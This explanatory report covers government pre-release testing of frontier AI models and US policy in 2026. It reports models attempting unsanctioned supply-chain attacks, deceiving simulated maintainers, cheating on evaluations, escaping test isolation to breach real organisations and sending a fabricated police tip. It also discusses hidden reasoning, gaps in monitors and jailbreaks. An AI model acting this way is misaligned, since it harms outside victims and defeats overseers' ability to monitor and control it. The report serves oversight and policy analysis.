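The British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly about putting AI to use, and said little about UK AISI. With Google DeepMind, the institute has a separate research memorandum. This arrangement is better because ministers' hopes for investment can conflict with the institute's duty to report unfavourable findings, and separate documents make that conflict easier to guard against.

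### One test, step by step

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's findings, so readers can follow this test from access to publication.

Even with an agreement like those above, the developer and the institute still have to settle which version of each model the testers will get, and this largely determines what they can learn. A released model usually has two layers of protection. Its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters scan what users ask and what the model answers. If testers get the model with both layers in place, they can measure how hard it is for an ordinary user to extract dangerous help. But if it refuses all their requests,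 they need a version with the protections reduced or removed to find out whether it could have answered. Such a version also shows what a criminal could do after getting around the protections. NIST says developers frequently supply these versions.

Reading a model's reasoning can also show testers whether it broke a rule by mistake or knowingly. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers normally see a summary at most, but UK AISI could read some of Astra's raw reasoning.

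UK AISI tested whether Astra would respect the limits of a task when breaking them might help it succeed. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computer systems, so Astra could not reach any real network.

In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the real target relies on. Its methods included deceiving the simulated people who maintained the software. When the testers changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Clearer instructions therefore prevented nearly all of the attacks, but a popular model may carry out so many tasks that even a low rate could lead to many attacks.

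Astra's reasoning makes the result harder to interpret. Astra frequently considered what the task allowed and still often went beyond it. It also frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a live network. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

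The institute also examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes without writing any working, compared with less than 4 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it warned that some of the maths problems might have been in the training data.

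The testers report their results to the developer, which decides what to do. OpenAI wrote that its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developers intend) made it confident enough to release Astra widely. It released the model although UK AISI had not been able to complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks. UK AISI also noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

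Publication is the last step. OpenAI published its card on the day of the release, and AISI published its own account 25 days later, on 28 September. The delay mattered because the two accounts gave different impressions of the model, and anyone deciding in early September whether to use Astra had only OpenAI's. OpenAI's overview describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI's post reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, a comparison missing from the summary of the test in OpenAI's card. Both statements can be true, since they rest on different tests.

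### A test that reached real people

UK AISI had good reason to keep Astra in a simulation, because agents it tested in an ordinary cyber evaluation in July 2026 took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute finds out what models can do by testing them under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet.

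Over four days and 122 attempts at two challenges, the institute's testers found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted these figures from the institute's technical paper. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed.

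The conditions that make a test informative can also make it dangerous. If testers cut the internet connection, they may miss what a model would do with one, and if they use a simulation, the model may notice. On 1 October, UK AISI described security changes to its test environment and the work still to do. It planned to monitor models during cyber tests by reading summaries of their reasoning, but this protection depends on the developers. When UK AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyber tasks.

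### What the cyber tests have found

The US and UK institutes published their first joint tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together. Both models were weak at hacking by later standards. In spring 2024, the best available models could barely complete beginners' cyber tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

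UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment and published that evaluation in April 2026. One of the two kinds of test it used was a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each of these challenges tests only a narrow skill, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps across several machines. So the institute also built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves a system that controls industrial equipment.

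In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
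| Mythos Preview, later version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that the later version was better. This is a problem for testing before release, because a developer can keep improving a model under the same name. An official who relied on the April results would have thought Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

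The ranges are easier than most real targets. Nobody defends them, they lack some common security tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The models also start with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the institute also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further.

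The institute also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It timed human experts on more than a third of its narrower cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. For each model, it then works out how long a task can be, in human time, before the model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend.

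It is hard to say by how much, because the suite was nearly too easy to measure the difference. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did so with the sixth once the testers lifted the token limit. The institute says it is building ranges with active defences, which should be harder.

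In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless someone reads through what a model did, its score may reflect skill at exploiting the test as well as skill at the task.

### Do developers fix what the testers find?

Testing a model before release is most useful if the developer can still act on the results. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but this description doesn't specify how many improvements developers have made or how important they were.

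The clearest cases on record date from September 2025. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could get past the agent's protections about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. It said it had redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. AISI also wrote that month about its voluntary work with both companies on model security.

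Both are real improvements, and the second is more valuable because it did more than close a single gap. But in both cases the developer itself reported the fix, and a company has much more reason to publicise flaws it fixed than flaws it decided not to fix.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri take their figure of dozens of vulnerabilities from the annual report of the UK science department, which runs UK AISI. The figure shows that testers are finding flaws. To show that testing makes models safer, the institutes would also need to publish how many of those flaws developers fixed before release and whether the fixes held up when testers tried again. They could do this without describing the flaws.

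UK AISI now also tests the internal monitors that developers use to catch misbehaving AI systems, and in July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking them. Work like this may do more good than another hacking test of a model, because a developer can use a better monitor on every model it runs.

### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. The 30 days of early access in the US order of June 2026 are voluntary, and UK AISI went without new models for 17 days that autumn when the White House asked developers to wait.

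Neither institute can stop a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, compares the American centre with the federal agency for road safety. That agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. An AI institute can test a model if the developer provides access, but it has no standard that the model must meet. The developer sees the results and decides whether to release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

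The institutes also cannot publish everything. Some details could help criminals, and developers will not share unreleased products with an institute that gives away their secrets. By May 2026, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had still not released. Officials can also run tests in classified settings, and specialists from across the government take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. This lets people who know about real weapons programmes help judge a model's answers, but it also makes the most worrying results the least likely to reach the public.

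No test can show that a model is safe. Tests can prove that a model is able to do something, but when it fails a task, the testers may only have lacked the time, money or right technique. OpenAI makes this point about its own evaluations and treats their results as a lower bound on what a model could do. UK AISI warns that its tests of Astra's behaviour covered a small range of bad actions and might have missed others. So when a company announces that government scientists tested its model before launch, this means only that the tests took place, not that the government approved the model.

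### Building a test together: DualChem

Good tests are hard to make and quickly become unreliable. Once questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. Governments therefore need questions that developers have not seen, and they often need outside help to write them.

One example is DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and other evaluation tools, published it in autumn 2026 after developing it with CAISSI under a research agreement from February 2025. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

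Earlier tests in this field mostly used plainly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse quite easily. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same chemical process can serve a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. This is closer to the problem developers face, since a chatbot that refused all such questions would be useless to chemists.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often assessed the severity of a question's dangerous uses differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

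This last result is the most useful to a government. It suggests that the models' refusals don't reflect a sensible weighing of risk against benefit, a problem developers can work on. Scale wanted to study "uplift", the extra help a novice gets from a model, but accuracy on written questions measures this only indirectly. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer or lack the equipment to use it. To measure uplift properly, researchers would have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

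Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions, while his company could build similar tests in any field officials cared about. This is an attractive offer for a centre with little money. But Scale has a commercial interest in governments needing more tests, and Meta, whose models they may want to examine, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. CAISI therefore has a reason to keep enough experts of its own to check Scale's questions, though these interests don't make the questions bad.

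### Money, leadership and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Most frontier models come from the US, but it spends far less than the UK on specialist testers. The gap is a little smaller in practice, because CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies and has partners such as Scale. But borrowed experts have other jobs, and a centre's own staff can build up skill from one model to the next. UK AISI's technical team has roughly tripled since May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers.

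The American centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who had just taken over when the centre announced its May agreements, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. A developer negotiating access to an unreleased model may reasonably wonder who will be running the centre when the test results are ready.

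In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. Scale released DualChem, and over the summer UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it had weaker cyber skills than the leading closed American models. The lack of reports matters more for closed American models, because outsiders have few other sources on them. AISI, by contrast, published at least five posts in October 2026 alone.

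Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings on subjects like cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that such work should be left to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

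Others think that being close to the president might give the centre more standing and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because a small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easily ignored, and a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if nobody with power reads it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. That may be sincere, though a company can also prefer a federal tester it knows, with no power to block a release, over a regulator with that power.

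The two sides are partly talking about different things, since closeness to the White House could make officials pay more attention to the centre's findings while making the public less able to trust them. Publishing reports again would answer much of the criticism, especially if they included results that embarrassed companies on good terms with the president. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer its specific questions and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

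UK AISI is not independent of politicians either, because it is a directorate of the science department. But so far it has had a larger budget and has regularly published reports, including one on its own failure in July.

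## How did companies shape the US order on early access to models?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine models that are unusually good at hacking before other organisations receive them. It is a good case for studying company influence because a late draft leaked and reporters traced some of the lobbying. But much of that reporting relies on unnamed sources, and Elon Musk, one of the people named in it, disputes it.

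### Mythos and the first drafts

Anthropic's Mythos Preview prompted the order. In April the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic limited the model's release to selected technology companies and financial institutions through Project Glasswing, which let them repair important software before criminals had a comparable tool.

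The White House soon began to influence who else could get access to Mythos. Officials reportedly blocked Anthropic from adding more companies to Glasswing on national security grounds. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model.

Officials were also consulting industry about a broader policy. In late April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology and security companies, and then their trade groups, according to two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use.

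At least one early draft of the order would have required developers to give officials access to new models before release, according to unnamed sources in The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). Tom's Hardware also mentions a draft that made access mandatory, and reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the planned order. The requirement was gone by late May.

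The White House had its own doubts about mandatory licensing, so the companies may not have been solely responsible for its removal. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." Just Security also argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without authority from a statute.

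Companies also tried to shorten the review. Some wanted it to last about 14 days, according to sources in a news report that The Portland Medium republished. The draft that reached Trump's desk allowed up to 90 days.

### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

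Unnamed sources told Axios that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Semafor's unnamed sources said the three men persuaded the White House to stop, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March but still attended official briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks then warned Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow new models. He also feared that a later president could easily make the vetting mandatory.

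PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve the order. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios.

Several outlets reported the lobbying, so it probably took place in some form, but its effect is harder to judge. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers may only have confirmed what he already thought. Another source, from the industry, said there were questions about why the Treasury would lead the work on software vulnerabilities when other agencies had more experience.

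The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary system. Their reasons may have been partly commercial, since Anthropic already faced informal restrictions on Mythos and a written procedure would have been more predictable. Meta and xAI had less to gain from a procedure and could lose time to a 90-day review while trying to catch up. None of the four companies has cited these commercial reasons for its position.

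### What the lobbying changed

Trump signed a revised order twelve days after he cancelled the ceremony. Gizmodo had obtained the May draft for its article *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, so readers can compare the two versions.

| Version | Early access for the government | Mandatory licensing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft, spring 2026 | Required before release | Not known | Unnamed sources |
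| May draft | Voluntary, for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Expressly ruled out | Leaked text |
| Signed order, 2 June | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Expressly ruled out | Published text |

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the drafts nearly identical but notes the shorter window. The ban on mandatory licensing was already in the May text, so the last-minute calls cannot explain it. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) likewise concluded that the signed version made some concessions but kept the plan's core, including classified government review.

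A concession of sixty days is still valuable to a developer. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which six models came out. During a 90-day review, a company could see several rivals release newer models before its own reached its first outside partners. A shorter review also gives the government less time to find flaws, and fewer days for each model if several arrive together.

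Anthropic's example may have influenced the order more than anyone's phone calls did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the framework closely resembles Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use a powerful model to repair software before more people get access to it. The main difference is that the order gives the government access first and lets it help choose which other organisations get early access.

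### How a model would go through the review

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were jointly responsible. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, had only a consulting role.

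A developer finishing a model that seems unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies test the model against the benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

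A developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, because the threshold is secret and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Under Biden's order, a company could calculate whether its training run would cross the threshold. The new benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

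If the NSA director designates the model, the developer can give the government access under conditions that protect its trade secrets. If that access begins on 1 March and lasts the full 30 days, the developer could release the model to other trusted partners on 31 March. Under the May draft, it might have waited until 30 May. The delay could be shorter because the government's access can begin while the developer is still running its own tests.

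The developer and the government choose the partners together. They might pick a bank, an electricity company and a firm that makes hospital software, each of which would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to these partners and sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. Some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

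The order does not let the NSA block a model's release, even if the agency finds something alarming. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The developer can also refuse to take part at any stage without a penalty under the order. However, a developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly can't sue on the basis of the order alone, because the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

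Early access can make organisations safer even if nobody can stop a model's release, because they can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Senator Bernie Sanders's statement that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", reported by Lennett, is therefore too harsh. But early access depends on the developer having a reason to cooperate.

### The unpublished framework

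The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time, according to The Next Web, but it did not publish the text. The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the administration would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

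OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they could comment on rules that the public could not read at that stage. Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and published test questions could give attackers ideas. It is much harder to justify keeping the procedure secret, such as how a company applies or how officials choose partners.

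It is also unclear who joined. Officials went over the framework with companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that attendees agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part. The companies may well have agreed informally, but outsiders have no signed text to hold them to.

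Fortune reported that smaller developers, which have fewer staff to send to Washington, were unhappy. Kristian Stout had anticipated this in June, welcoming the order's voluntary approach but warning that classified benchmarks could lead to gatekeeping that favours established companies (International Center for Law & Economics, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

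The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, so they could not confirm whether any model had gone through it. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished with them, which suggests that some reviews were under way. An industry source had already raised with Axios in May the question of whether a company that shared a model with Washington could still give it to allied countries for testing.

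The order may also explain why CAISI stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had instructed the centre to pause the reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without using the order. It directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

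The department used export-control law, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic reportedly could not check its users' nationalities reliably in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and complained that the letter gave no specific details. It warned that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The warning has some merit, because no safeguard so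 far has resisted every attack.

The government's concern was reasonable if the jailbreak worked well, since officials had worried for two months that a model with these abilities could reach criminals. But export controls were a poor way to address that concern, because an American hacker could have used the same jailbreak. The directive stopped Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners.

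On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The restriction had lasted 18 days.

### How voluntary is the arrangement?

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6 and showed the government its plans. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

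This closely resembled the process in the order, although officials had not finished the framework. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Center is critical of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

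Their description persuasively explains the companies' incentives. A developer that has just watched a rival lose its best products overnight will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government. But the Center goes too far in saying the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The reported reason for the export controls was a security flaw, and Anthropic had no finished framework to reject. OpenAI also did not say it agreed because of what happened to Anthropic.

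Sacks had feared that the order would turn into a licensing system. Within six weeks of his call to Trump, officials had something close to one, but they created it through export controls and an informal request. A shorter review period did little to protect companies from such powers outside the order. In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that it was dangerous to have no settled procedure, quoting Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the existing arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

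### The Pentagon dispute and unequal treatment

Anthropic was in conflict with the government before it announced Mythos. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* dates the designation to February 2026 and reports that the dispute began after Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and for autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued to overturn the designation. The case was unresolved in June, and in August the Center for American Progress described the administration as still fighting for the designation in federal courts.

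The dispute makes it harder to trust officials' later decisions about the company. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving officials a say in who gets early access could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Officials could do this without banning a model, by taking the full 30 days with one developer's model and a week with another's, or by objecting to a disfavoured company's most important customers as partners.

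There is some evidence that the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI unequally. In tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, but Kahn found that the government had not scrutinized OpenAI's plans to widen access as closely as Anthropic's. Two weeks after Commerce used a binding directive against Anthropic, OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

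The differences may have innocent explanations. Mythos came first, and Fable 5 was already in use when officials learned of the jailbreak, while OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6. The administration also withdrew the controls within three weeks and later let Anthropic review the draft framework, which would have been unlikely if it wanted to exclude the company. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

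The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing the procedure and recording how long each review takes. The Center wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a law would give officials more formal power than the June order does, but would also give a company grounds to challenge a decision like the one Anthropic received on 12 June.

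## What does the 2026 White House accord commit companies to?

The June order mainly addressed what attackers could do with a powerful model. By September, officials and companies were also worried about AI agents, which had broken into outside organisations without anyone telling them to. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 covers both dangers, but its wording on hacking clearly reflects the summer's break-ins.

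### Agents that left their tests

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, looked into the attack in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

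Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

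He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. His own tally is more than 80, but his company sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason for some caution about that figure.

The delays he lists are as worrying as the number of incidents. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. This went undetected for 72 days, which would put its discovery on 28 September, the day before the companies signed the accord.

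### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with that title on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI (2026). Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call.

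An evaluator who works inside a company could see much more than a government institute that gets a model shortly before release. The summer's incidents happened during training and testing, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

Trump was less receptive. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that he blamed the concerns on "negative forces" and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". But less than three weeks after the essay, he signed a text that asked companies to guard against some of the same dangers.

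### One page, signed after lunch

The executives signed the accord at the end of a White House lunch on 29 September about AI safety, the industry's growth and new data centres. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the six who signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

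The accord is one page long. Its full title describes it as "A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). The text refers to "every company" that trains or deploys frontier models, but only six signed it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that far more companies deploy models than train them, and that it is unclear whether the deployers will follow the accord.

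### The four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the commitments at length. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
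2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and see that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the work, receives reports from both the internal and the outside checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

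To see how the layers should work together, suppose a company is training an agent to find flaws in software. The agent should be able to reach only a set of practice machines, but an engineer has accidentally left open a connection to a public code-sharing site.

In the first layer, the company blocks all traffic except to approved addresses, and a monitor alerts staff if the agent tries to go elsewhere. But the engineer's mistake is in the list of approved addresses, so the connection goes through. The monitor reads only the agent's written reasoning, which doesn't mention the site. The agent uploads a malicious package, several strangers install it, and nobody at the company notices.

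The internal team's job is to test the controls, so it doesn't have to wait for an incident. It makes a harmless test agent contact a forbidden address 20 times and finds that the monitor reports only eight of the attempts. The team then searches the old logs and discovers the upload. Engineers close the connection and install a second monitor that watches the network traffic itself.

A few weeks later, after the internal team has reported the problem as solved, the external auditor repeats the test. The new monitor catches all 20 attempts on the computers where the incident happened. But the company also trains agents at a second site, and nobody has installed the monitor there.

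The board committee now has two reports that disagree. It can order managers to install the monitor at the second site by a deadline, and the accord makes it responsible for seeing that they do. It could also ask them to suspend training there until the work is finished, but the accord does not require this.

If the committee instead believes managers who say that the second site poses little risk, none of the four layers gives the auditor anyone else to warn. They also do not require the company to tell the people who installed the malicious package.

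The full set of layers would still be an improvement for a company that had only the first two. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the outside auditor and the board committee are likely to make the most difference. Both give someone other than the engineers and their managers a reason to look for problems. The accord also helps by covering training, when many of the agents caused trouble.

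### What the text leaves out

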